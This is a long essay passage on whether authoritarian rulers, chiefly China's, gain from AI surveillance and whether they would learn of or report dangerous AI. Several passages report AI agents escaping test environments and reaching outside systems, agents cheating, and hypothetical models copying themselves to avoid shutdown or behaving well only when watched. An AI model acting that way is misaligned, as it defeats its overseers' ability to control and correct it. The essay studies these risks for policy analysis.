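### Arresting more and spending less on welfare

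*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) offers a theory of why rulers value surveillance so highly. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a ruler doesn't know which of them would organise a revolt. He therefore has to spend on welfare and public services for everyone, to stop moderates joining the radicals. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

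Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and the rest finished later. Xu compared counties in the two groups before and after the rollout and estimated that the system raised spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 percent.

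The second phase added street cameras. Counties that received them early detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. The average was 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled.

After the first phase, counties with the system spent roughly 29 million yuan more on security than they otherwise would have and, as Xu's theory predicts, roughly 31 million less on welfare. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere.

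The difference in detentions had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that ordinary obedience fades too, as people get used to the cameras and reconsider the risk of breaking rules. If so, a regime has to keep improving its surveillance to get the same effect.

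Xu also thinks digital surveillance makes rulers less dependent on soldiers, and so less exposed to coups. This benefits the ruler personally and gives him a reason to prefer machines to the ambitious subordinates whom, as Harari notes, autocrats have usually feared most.

### What fear does to the data

Rulers have always had trouble learning what frightened people think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) points out that they run secret opinion polls and petition systems for this reason. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues that AI systems face the same problem. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his summary of the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which the more a government represses people, the less useful information their words contain, and the worse an AI trained on those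 words performs. Using an experiment and data on Chinese censorship, Yang found that AI was less accurate at censoring where there had already been more censorship and repression.

Suppose 10,000 people in a city want to complain online about the mayor, but fear silences 95 percent of them. That leaves 500 complaints to train the AI on, all from people who are unusually brave or careless. If the mayor does something outrageous and the other 9,500 speak up, the AI may not detect their complaints. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and cultural references to get past the censors, which makes even the complaints that appear harder to detect.

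Yang writes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data cannot solve the problem. More posts by frightened people would add little, but a government can also use posts by people who aren't frightened. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that censors might turn to X and Facebook, where people discuss Chinese politics more openly. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang (2023) argues that autocracies have an advantage because they can take data from democracies, while democracies take in data that repression has distorted.

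Yang and Beraja and colleagues studied different tasks, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. People can respond to repression by hiding their opinions, which makes it harder for a system to predict who will attend a protest. Repression does little damage to a system that identifies who attended one, because people can't easily change their faces.

Even good information doesn't stop a protest unless somebody acts on it. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes work by Han Zhang, who notes that regimes have relied on local police and neighbourhood "grid workers" to follow up on surveillance, and have had little ability to check whether these people were patrolling and reporting.

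### Machines that agree with the leader

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) worry more that a ruler's AI will mislead him than that it will miss dissidents. Democratic governments get corrections from voters, journalists and opposition parties, but an authoritarian government that relies on machine learning instead may get results that only repeat its own assumptions.

They give the example of a system that learns to identify dissidents from arrest records. If police have mostly arrested members of one ethnic group, the system will direct them to more members of that group, and the new arrests will seem to prove it right. The data also reflect what the leader already believes, since his ideology shapes what officials measure and what they tell the system to look for. In a democracy, people harmed by this bias can protest or sue, but an autocracy may punish those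 who point it out.

Online censorship can do similar damage. Farrell and colleagues cite speculation in a 2013 study that China was slow to delete some complaints because leaders learned about local problems from them. A system that removed complaints immediately would make the internet calmer but leave leaders less informed. Xi has questioned "uniform quantitative targets" in his campaign against poverty, after officials moved poor villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics.

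Farrell and colleagues offer no measurements, but recent Chinese history gives their argument some support. In late November 2022, after a decade of spending on surveillance, crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later traced many of the protesters, which fits the distinction between identifying people and predicting what they will do.

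This weakens the claim that AI makes the population predictable. It also matters for loss of control, because a ruler who learns about his country through AI systems may rely on the same systems to check whether they are working properly. Officials who hide bad news from him would make this worse.

### Graduates without jobs

AI could also cause unrest by taking people's jobs. Veitch's warning about redundant and resentful citizens applies especially to graduates, because language models can do much of the office work they trained for. China had 12.22 million new graduates in 2025, and its education ministry expected 12.7 million in 2026. If AI eliminated the jobs that one in twenty graduates would have taken, about 635,000 more graduates would be looking for work each year.

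They would join a weak job market. In August 2025, the official unemployment rate among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students reached 18.9 percent, the highest since the statistics bureau began excluding students at the end of 2023. Nobody has shown how much of that unemployment is due to AI. The property slump and the government's crackdown on private tutoring, which had employed many graduates, had already badly weakened the job market.

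Fear of job losses gives a ruler a reason to slow the replacement of workers, but he can do that without stopping anyone from training more capable models. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker who collected map data just because it had switched to AI. The government could extend that protection to every office in China without halting any training runs.

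If graduates did protest, the research on police purchases suggests that local officials would respond by buying more AI.

### Keeping the cameras and halting the frontier

All the measured benefits come from narrow systems that do what their operators ask. A facial-recognition program doesn't make plans or copy itself to other computers. A regime could in principle keep using such programs while stopping companies from training general models that might escape control. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how much the two kinds of AI rely on the same models, chips and companies.

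Tools for political control and general-purpose AI increasingly share models. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 items that appeared to be for a language model meant to flag sensitive content, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring foreign social media for protests about China. The tool apparently ran on a model that Meta, an American company, had released for anyone to download.

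Censors have a reason to want more general models instead of narrow systems, partly because general models reduce Yang's problem. A model trained on uncensored text from around the world can already recognize political criticism, so it needs fewer Chinese examples. It may also detect a new pun that a simpler filter would miss.

It doesn't follow that the regime needs the most capable models, and a rough calculation suggests that censorship requires very little computing power by frontier standards. A language model does about two calculations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it reads. Suppose a government screens 1 billion posts a day, using 300 tokens for each post and its instructions, with a model of 30 billion parameters. The daily total is

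10⁹ × 300 × 2 × (30 × 10⁹) = 1.8 × 10²² calculations.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations over 100 days needs 5 × 10²⁴ a day, about 280 times as many as the censors need. If each chip did 2 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the censors would need about 1,000 chips and the training run about 290,000. A limit on the largest training runs could therefore leave China's censorship unaffected. It might even help the censors by freeing chips and engineers for other work.

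Companies are harder to separate. The facial-recognition suppliers that Beraja and colleagues studied include specialists such as Yitu, but also Baidu, which trains general language models. If a pause cost Baidu so much money that it neglected its other products, the police might get worse facial recognition. But a ruler could prevent this by paying the company to keep supplying them, and the expense would hurt him much less than losing control of a frontier model.

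| Use of AI | What it needs | Effect of halting frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching faces to identity photos | Cameras, photos and a narrow model | Almost none |
| Flagging forbidden posts | An existing language model and some examples | Small, though new slang may get harder to catch |
| Searching and summarising police files | An existing language model | Small |
| Investigating people and giving orders with little supervision | Autonomous agents more reliable than today's | Large |

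The last use matters most for loss of control. Zhang's point about street-level agents explains why a ruler might want it. An AI agent could read the surveillance reports, decide whom to detain and check that officers had gone, and it would never take bribes or sleep on duty. It would also have access to police databases and the authority to send armed officers to people's homes. As a regime tries to remove unreliable people from policing, it comes closer to relying on the kind of AI that a pause is meant to prevent.

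### Which way the benefits push

The argument that the benefits of control will outweigh fear of AI rests mainly on who gets those benefits and when. A police chief who buys AI after a protest may have a quieter city within months, and preventing some future system from escaping control is not the chief's responsibility. Local agencies made most of the purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied. If each agency adopts slightly more autonomous software after each protest, the state could come to depend on AI agents without its leader ever deciding that it should. If the leader later ordered the agents removed, police departments would be short-staffed because they had stopped hiring officers to do that work.

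Rulers may also think they need better AI because their opponents have it. A government that shares Chen Yixin's fear of AI-generated political rumours will want models at least as capable as those producing them.

On the opposite view, a ruler who relies on AI for his own safety has more to lose if it disobeys. A fault in the system that watches his generals could end his rule, so he should pay for testing, monitoring and reliable ways to shut systems down. China already has some practice in controlling models, because its developers must train them to avoid forbidden political topics. But such training can be easy to undo. In February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model, the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer the questions DeepSeek had trained the model to avoid.

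A politically obedient model can still be unsafe, though. It could refuse to discuss the Tiananmen killings and still copy itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. If officials judge control by a model's answers, they may approve a dangerous system because those answers are politically acceptable. A demand for reliable control helps prevent catastrophe only if it also covers how the model behaves outside political conversations.

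AI that strengthens a ruler's control can make him more or less cautious, depending on whether he can have it without frontier AI. In the earlier payoff example, a ruler whose rival pauses will race if the risk from his own AI is below about 3 percent. If narrow surveillance halved all the other risks to his rule whether he raced or not, he would race only below about 1.5 percent, because he would have less to gain from racing. If he could get the same protection only by racing, the threshold would rise to about 3.5 percent.

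The studies support the cautious version for the AI that regimes have used so far, since its measured benefits came from systems far less advanced than today's frontier. China could give up the largest training runs and keep nearly all of those benefits. Its rulers would therefore lose less from a pause, but other governments would have to accept an agreement that leaves Chinese surveillance alone and might free resources for it. Those governments would also do better to negotiate before police forces come to depend on autonomous agents, because a pause after that would take away some of the regime's control over the population.

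## How officials handle warnings and accidents

A ruler can halt a dangerous AI model only if somebody tells him about it. Engineers, company managers and provincial officials are best placed to tell him, but many of them would suffer for bringing bad news. If they keep quiet, a ruler who sincerely fears losing control of AI may wrongly believe he is safe.

The less likely officials are to report a danger, the less their silence should reassure a ruler. Suppose he sees a 10 percent chance that a developer in his country has built a model that will escape and end his rule, and then he hears no warnings. The chance falls to about 1 percent if officials would report such a model 90 percent of the time, but only to about 8 percent if they would report it 20 percent of the time. In the earlier worked example, the ruler races at 1 percent and holds back at 8 percent, whatever his rival does. A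 ruler who overestimates his officials' honesty could therefore race when it was in his interest to hold back.

### A ceiling on deaths

China has tried to make officials care about safety by tying their careers to it. AEA's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, describes a programme begun in 2004. The central government wanted to cut accidental deaths by a set percentage each year and divided the national target among the provinces. A province might have a "death ceiling" of 1,300 workplace deaths. Its leaders could still hope for promotion if they reported 1,300 deaths, but one more would probably end that hope.

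Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio above one meant a missed target. Suspiciously many provinces had ratios at or just below one. The figures for the first three quarters of the year showed no such pattern, which suggests that officials adjusted the totals at the end of the year.

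Fisman and Wang think manipulation very likely, though some of the adjustment could have been real. A governor with 1,290 deaths by December, for example, might have closed the coal mines until January. Officials could have manipulated the count by misclassifying deaths, and Fisman and Wang don't claim that they hid bodies. Fisman notes that police in Chicago, also under pressure to meet targets, reportedly reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

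The bunching doesn't show that the whole 45 percent decline was false. A province that had 1,340 deaths and reported 1,300 would have hidden only 3 percent of them. Fisman and Wang also found larger declines where provinces gave safety incentives to city officials, though those officials could also falsify their numbers.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (NBER, 2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, gives better evidence that safety targets changed behaviour. It found that listed industrial companies with a former senior official among their top managers had higher worker death rates and few if any safety inspections. The link between political connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where officials' promotions depended on meeting safety targets. So the targets probably saved some lives while also making the statistics less reliable.

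AI incidents would be much easier to hide than deaths. If Beijing allowed each province three serious AI incidents a year, officials could record a fourth as a "software fault", and there would be no bereaved family to question it. AI developers would also attract retired officials as employees, who could help keep inspectors away.

### Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. News of the accident reached Mikhail Gorbachev quickly, but it understated the damage. *From the Diary of Vitaly I. Vorotnikov*, by a Politburo member, records that the plant director first reported that the fire was out and the reactor had shut down, apparently undamaged. The director may have believed this. The Soviet Union had told its engineers for years that such an explosion couldn't happen, and the plant lacked instruments that could measure the highest radiation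 levels.

Officials began evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion at Chernobyl. On the morning of 28 April, detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up the fallout, and the Swedes raised the alarm before Moscow did (Hushtyn 2021, *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened*). Soviet television broadcast a few sentences about the accident that evening. Sources differ on when the full Politburo first discussed it. The date is 28 April in the record in the National Security Archive's *Chernobyl Declassified Files Translated 4*, but 29 April in the documents that Yaroshinskaya (2011) describes in *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets*. Gorbachev did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

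Secrecy had also helped cause the accident. When operators shut down this type of reactor, its control rods could briefly raise the power before lowering it. Engineers had measured the effect at another station in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. A Soviet document translated by the National Security Archive states more generally that people had known of the design's weak spot for 15 years.

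The Soviet leadership had silenced some of its own experts. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* records Gorbachev complaining in July 1986 that somebody had "gagged" Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's chief designer, after a 1979 article that questioned building nuclear stations in crowded areas. Gorbachev also complained that there were not enough radiation meters.

By that month, the Politburo knew that both the reactor's design and its staff were at fault, according to an essay by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, reposted by mashupmaster in *Hidden Cold War History*. Yet in Vienna in August, Soviet experts surprised foreign colleagues with their candour about the accident but blamed mainly the operators. After an AI accident, a government might likewise share a detailed account that left out the flaw in its best model.

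### What changed afterwards

Chernobyl also provides some of the best evidence that an authoritarian government can learn from a disaster. The Soviet Union changed the control rods in its other reactors of the same type and supported a treaty requiring countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* dates the treaty's adoption to 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The treaty came into force a month later and now has 136 parties. A companion treaty, adopted the same day, covers emergency help. The Soviet Union signed both on the first day and ratified them that December, well before the United States did.

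After the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk seven years earlier, by contrast, Soviet officials issued denials for years. Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West explains part of the difference. Radiation from Chernobyl had also crossed borders, so foreigners already knew about the accident. Governments give up little by promising to report accidents that others will detect anyway, and the treaty doesn't require its members to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

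The treaty also doesn't guarantee an honest report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it most probably came from the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there. No monitoring network would detect an AI model copying itself out of a laboratory, so an AI version of the treaty would depend much more on each government's honesty. A channel for reporting AI incidents, such as the one Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, can carry only what officials in each capital know and choose to share.

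### SARS and Covid-19

The first known patient with SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, fell ill in Guangdong province on 16 November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) 87 days later, on 11 February 2003. In April, a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government admitted. On 20 April, the government raised its count of cases in the city from 37 to 339, and the Party removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor.

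China then built a reporting system to bypass local officials. From 2004, hospitals could report infectious diseases online directly to the national disease-control centre. China also accepted international rules, in force from 2007, that require countries to notify the WHO of a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. At the end of March 2013, China told the WHO that a new bird flu, H7N9, had infected people, about six weeks after the first patient fell ill. It published the virus's genetic sequences almost immediately.

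The system failed at the start of Covid-19. On 27 December 2019, a doctor in Wuhan, Zhang Jixian, reported several patients with an unusual pneumonia to local officials. The online system could have sent such reports straight to Beijing, but Wuhan's health authorities wanted to approve them first. On 3 January, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. The city reported no new cases for most of the next two weeks, while local and provincial leaders held their annual political meetings. Members of an expert team sent by Beijing later said that nobody in Wuhan had told them about infected medical staff.

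The central government also concealed the danger. On 14 January, the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the situation was grave, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public did not learn that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January, 24 days after Zhang's report. Wuhan's mayor said on state television that he had needed authorisation to release information.

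Three days after the public announcement, the government closed off a city of 11 million people. It clearly had the capacity to act, but the delay did serious harm. Researchers led by a team at the University of Southampton estimated in 2020 that acting three weeks earlier could have prevented 95 percent of China's cases up to the end of February.

Automatic reporting has worked better. Before 2013, local staff could tamper with the air-pollution readings they sent to Beijing. China then installed monitors that transmit readings automatically. Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2022) compared cities' reported pollution just before and after the switch, and found that it jumped by 35 percent and stayed higher. Some officials still cheated. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into the monitors, and a court later jailed them. But the monitors sent readings without anyone having to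 decide to report them, whereas the disease-reporting system in Wuhan relied on people to enter each case and wait for someone to approve it.

### The same habits in democracies

Officials and companies in democracies hide dangers too. After a fire at Britain's Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report, fearing that it would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States. The public didn't see it for about thirty years. In Japan, Tepco took two months to admit that fuel had melted down at Fukushima in 2011, and a later inquiry found that the company's president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown".

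Boeing left a new flight-control program out of the pilots' manual for its 737 MAX, an omission that resembles the secrecy about Chernobyl's control rods. In October 2018 the program repeatedly pushed an airliner's nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 more. China's aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX the next day, two days before the American regulator did, though grounding a foreign company's aircraft is easier than grounding a domestic company's.

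Still, authoritarian governments seem to distort information more. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official economic growth with growth in night-time light measured by satellite, which governments can't easily falsify. He estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by about a third, for example by reporting about 4 percent when the true figure is 3.

In any country, the first person to notice a danger has reasons to keep quiet, but democracies have more people who can expose it later. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a congressional committee published employees' internal messages, relatives of the dead sued, and journalists interviewed engineers. In China, the doctors Jiang Yanyong and Li Wenliang raised alarms about SARS and Covid-19. The authorities later placed Jiang under house arrest, and they apologized for their treatment of Li only after he had died of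 Covid-19. For an AI accident, though, even exposure within a year or two might come too late.

### Who would notice a dangerous model

The developer's staff would usually see the first signs of a problem. In its July 2026 technical report on Kimi K3, Moonshot disclosed that AI agents had crashed its systems during early experiments. It also warned that more capable agents explore their environment more aggressively and may try to cheat. Chinese developers therefore sometimes publish unflattering information without being ordered to.

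The Chinese government mainly notices problems that a user could see. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that inspectors found three ByteDance products failing to label AI-generated content properly, and that the internet regulator summoned the operators. Detecting a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched requires different skills and access to the laboratory. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors and encourage researchers to test open models, but The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

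| Who might notice | Whom they would tell | What they would risk |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the developer | A manager | Their job; prosecution if they tell foreigners something the state considers secret |
| The company | The internet regulator, usually its provincial office | A delayed launch and lost contracts |
| A provincial official | Beijing | Blame for the failure; harm to a valued local company |
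| A state or university laboratory | The ministry that funds it | Funding and access to models |
| A foreign tester | The press or their own government | Little, but they can test only released models |

Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. The rules would probably cover damage by an AI agent to another company's computers, but probably not a dangerous ability found during training, because no incident would have happened yet.

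Chinese companies that report a danger to foreigners before telling their own government risk punishment. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used across the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Researchers at a Chinese laboratory who found a danger common to Chinese and American models would have this case in mind when deciding whether to tell American colleagues first.

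### After the Kimi K3 report

In August 2026, an American company, Frontier Security, reported that Kimi K3 had left its test environment. Britain's AI Security Institute had only published the free software that Frontier used, though some accounts, including the one in The Straits Times, connected the institute with the incident. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the institute denied any part in the test and blamed the way Frontier had set up the software.

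Moonshot declined to comment, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). News coverage in August and September mentioned no public response from a Chinese regulator. Beijing was readier to answer in public when the dispute was about trade. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates a statement rejecting American accusations that Moonshot had copied American models to build Kimi K3.

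This silence is weak evidence of concealment, because the testers and the institute disagreed about whose fault the incident was. Censors also did not keep the story out of the Chinese press. National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) covered it in detail, though it emphasized that Chinese models were worse at hacking than American ones. It also quoted a former Hugging Face executive who wanted independent auditors in place before models became more dangerous.

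American developers faced more public pressure that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had left test environments, and those models had also got into outside systems. Twenty-nine members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI demanding an explanation, and 22 wrote to Anthropic. No Chinese legislator publicly asked Moonshot anything comparable. Britain's AISI also disclosed an incident. Its *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents under test had acted against real people and organisations.

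Foreigners could examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released it for anyone to download. The British and American institutes tested it in July, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks if someone told it to and gave it initial access. If Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models, foreigners could no longer check them this way.

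### Treaties written for another kind of state

Many treaty proposals assume that each country will have a regulator able to resist its own government. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators independence from politicians and the power to stop training runs, revoke licences and prosecute developers. China could make such an agency independent in law, but the Communist Party would still choose the agency's leaders and could overrule them. Under pressure, the agency might accept an under-reported training run, then a weakened safety test, and eventually protect the developer it was supposed to supervise.

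The second weak point is local government. Provinces compete for AI companies, so a provincial official may delay an inspection or warn the company that one is coming. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent inspection teams that didn't answer to the provinces.

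A treaty could build on that experience by requiring competence and checkable results instead of independence. China's civilian nuclear industry offers a model. Its safety regulator is part of a government ministry but has a good reputation, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit selected plants. An AI treaty could likewise require central inspectors. It could also offer provincial inspectors equipment and training, which would let foreigners see how they work. The Party committees inside technology companies might help too, since they can report to Beijing without going through company managers.

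More central control helps if provinces or companies are hiding things from Beijing, but it makes matters worse if Beijing itself wants to cheat. Every inspector would then work for the government that is cheating, as they did in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Foreign governments would need information that doesn't pass through Chinese officials, such as readings sent from data centres to Beijing and an international agency at the same time.

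A ruler who distrusts his subordinates has his own reason to want automatic readings, as Beijing did with air pollution. This is one of the few areas where his interests closely overlap with those of foreigners, since the readings would let both him and them learn about a training run that a province had helped to hide. But he could install the instruments and keep the readings to himself.

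## What governments have said and done in diplomacy

If a ruler does not share the readings from his data centres, foreign governments have to judge him by his public words and actions. Most of these reveal little, because a leader who plans to race can praise human control of AI as warmly as one who plans to stop. Actions that a government would avoid if it did not mean what it says are more useful evidence.

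In 1997 James Fearon, who popularised the idea of audience costs, described two ways of sending such a signal. A government sinks costs when it uses resources up front that it cannot recover, for example by moving an army to a border. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it backs down, for example by making a public promise to an ally. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), and also considered costs that a government bears in instalments, as it would if it admitted foreign inspectors every year.

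Suppose foreign governments think a leader is as likely to cheat on a pause as to keep it. If a sincere leader would give a speech about human control 95 percent of the time and a cheat would give one 90 percent of the time, the speech raises the chance that he is sincere from 50 to 51 percent. Now suppose a sincere leader would let foreigners install instruments in a data centre 60 percent of the time, and a cheat only 10 percent. Starting again from 50 percent, the chance that he is sincere rises to 86 percent if he lets them in and falls to 31 percent if he doesn't.

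### Who speaks for China

Xi Jinping's words carry the most authority. In April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party, he called for systems to monitor AI, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies, so that the technology stays "safe, reliable and controllable". In the same speech he urged the officials to overcome China's weakness in advanced chips and basic software. An instruction to subordinates commits a leader slightly more than a speech to foreigners does, because officials may act on it. But these two goals would conflict if safety required slowing down, and Xi did not say which should then come first.

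In July 2026 Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reported. He used almost the same words at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Repeating the promise constrains him a little, since a Chinese model that escaped human control would now embarrass him personally.

A commitment to human control doesn't bind governments tightly, because nobody has defined the term well enough to prove a breach. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China listed the traits of weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could expand its own abilities beyond human expectations. The list shows that Chinese diplomats were thinking about loss of control four years before Xi's speech. But few armies would want such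 a weapon anyway, so a state gives up almost nothing by renouncing it.

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency and secret police. He can make commitments for his own ministry, but other bodies regulate AI companies. In his September article, he warned of political rumours, hacking, foreign spies who use AI to collect data, Chinese users who enter secrets into foreign AI products, and foreign governments that restrict China's access to technology. Nearly all of these dangers come from foreigners or careless citizens, and the summary in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) does not mention AI escaping its operators' control. A security minister risks nothing by blaming rivals and might win a larger budget by doing so.

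Two of Chen's proposals could still help. He wants a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning, and faster progress on laws that cover AI research and development as well as use. Such laws could cover unreleased models, which China's current rules mostly don't, even if Chen wants them for other reasons.

The clearest Chinese warnings have come from people with no power to commit the state. At the end of April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, to a discussion on Capitol Hill. Both have advised the Chinese government on AI governance. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript in which Zeng says there is no scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe and no practical method for doing so. He adds that he, Xue and Max Tegmark had all backed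 a statement calling for a halt to its development. Xue argued that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Xue also said China avoids heavy punishment for AI companies unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

The Chinese government risked very little by letting the two professors speak, since it can easily disown them. Sanders probably risked more by inviting them. Fox News accused him of "cozying up" to Chinese officials, a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

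Chinese state media have been much less friendly to the idea of slowing down. In September, the Global Times attacked Anthropic's call for slower AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, The Straits Times reported. The Global Times belongs to the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, but it is a nationalist tabloid whose editorials often go further than official policy. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Neither outlet decides policy, but when both take the same position, officials probably at least approve of it.

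### From Bletchley to Lima

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories. The declaration imposed no obligations, so a government that did not believe the warning had little reason to refuse to sign.

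The statement from the follow-up meeting in Seoul six months later was slightly more demanding. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended the meeting but did not sign. The United States has also refused to sign mild texts, such as the statement of the February 2025 summit in Paris, which China signed.

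American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

China conceded a little more in the statement than the United States did. Washington had adopted the same rule for itself a month earlier. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted making such a declaration and had avoided nuclear arms talks altogether for months. By agreeing, China gave up some of the ambiguity it usually keeps about its nuclear forces. But nobody can check the promise, and it didn't start a regular exchange. Official talks on AI safety stopped for about two years after Geneva, according to Thorbecke.

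### A dialogue inside the trade talks

The talks resumed in September 2026 after an apparent near miss. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, recounts a CNN story from 18 September. According to CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, which led to a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were ready to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

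Two days after the CNN report, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for eight hours. Wang thinks the near miss led to the agreement that followed, but neither government has connected the two events.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 26 September, Chinese time, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

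Neither text explains what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Wang describes a disagreement over who decides what is a serious threat to national security, and says China resists any arrangement that lets the Americans define it. If a Chinese model copied itself to servers in Singapore, for example, Beijing could call it a commercial matter and stay silent without breaking its word.

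Agreeing to set up the channel therefore carried little risk. But a government that used it to report an accident in one of its own laboratories would admit weakness to a rival, and might invite sanctions or lawsuits. The first such report would be a much stronger signal of willingness to cooperate than the agreement.

The channel also serves a different kind of predictability from the one Musk and Tegmark emphasise. If Americans had boarded a Chinese ship because people believed a chatbot's error, they would have caused a crisis between two states without anyone losing control of an AI system. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which fits the same purpose. A ruler who thinks his own engineers have AI fully under control can still want these measures because he fears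 an accidental war.

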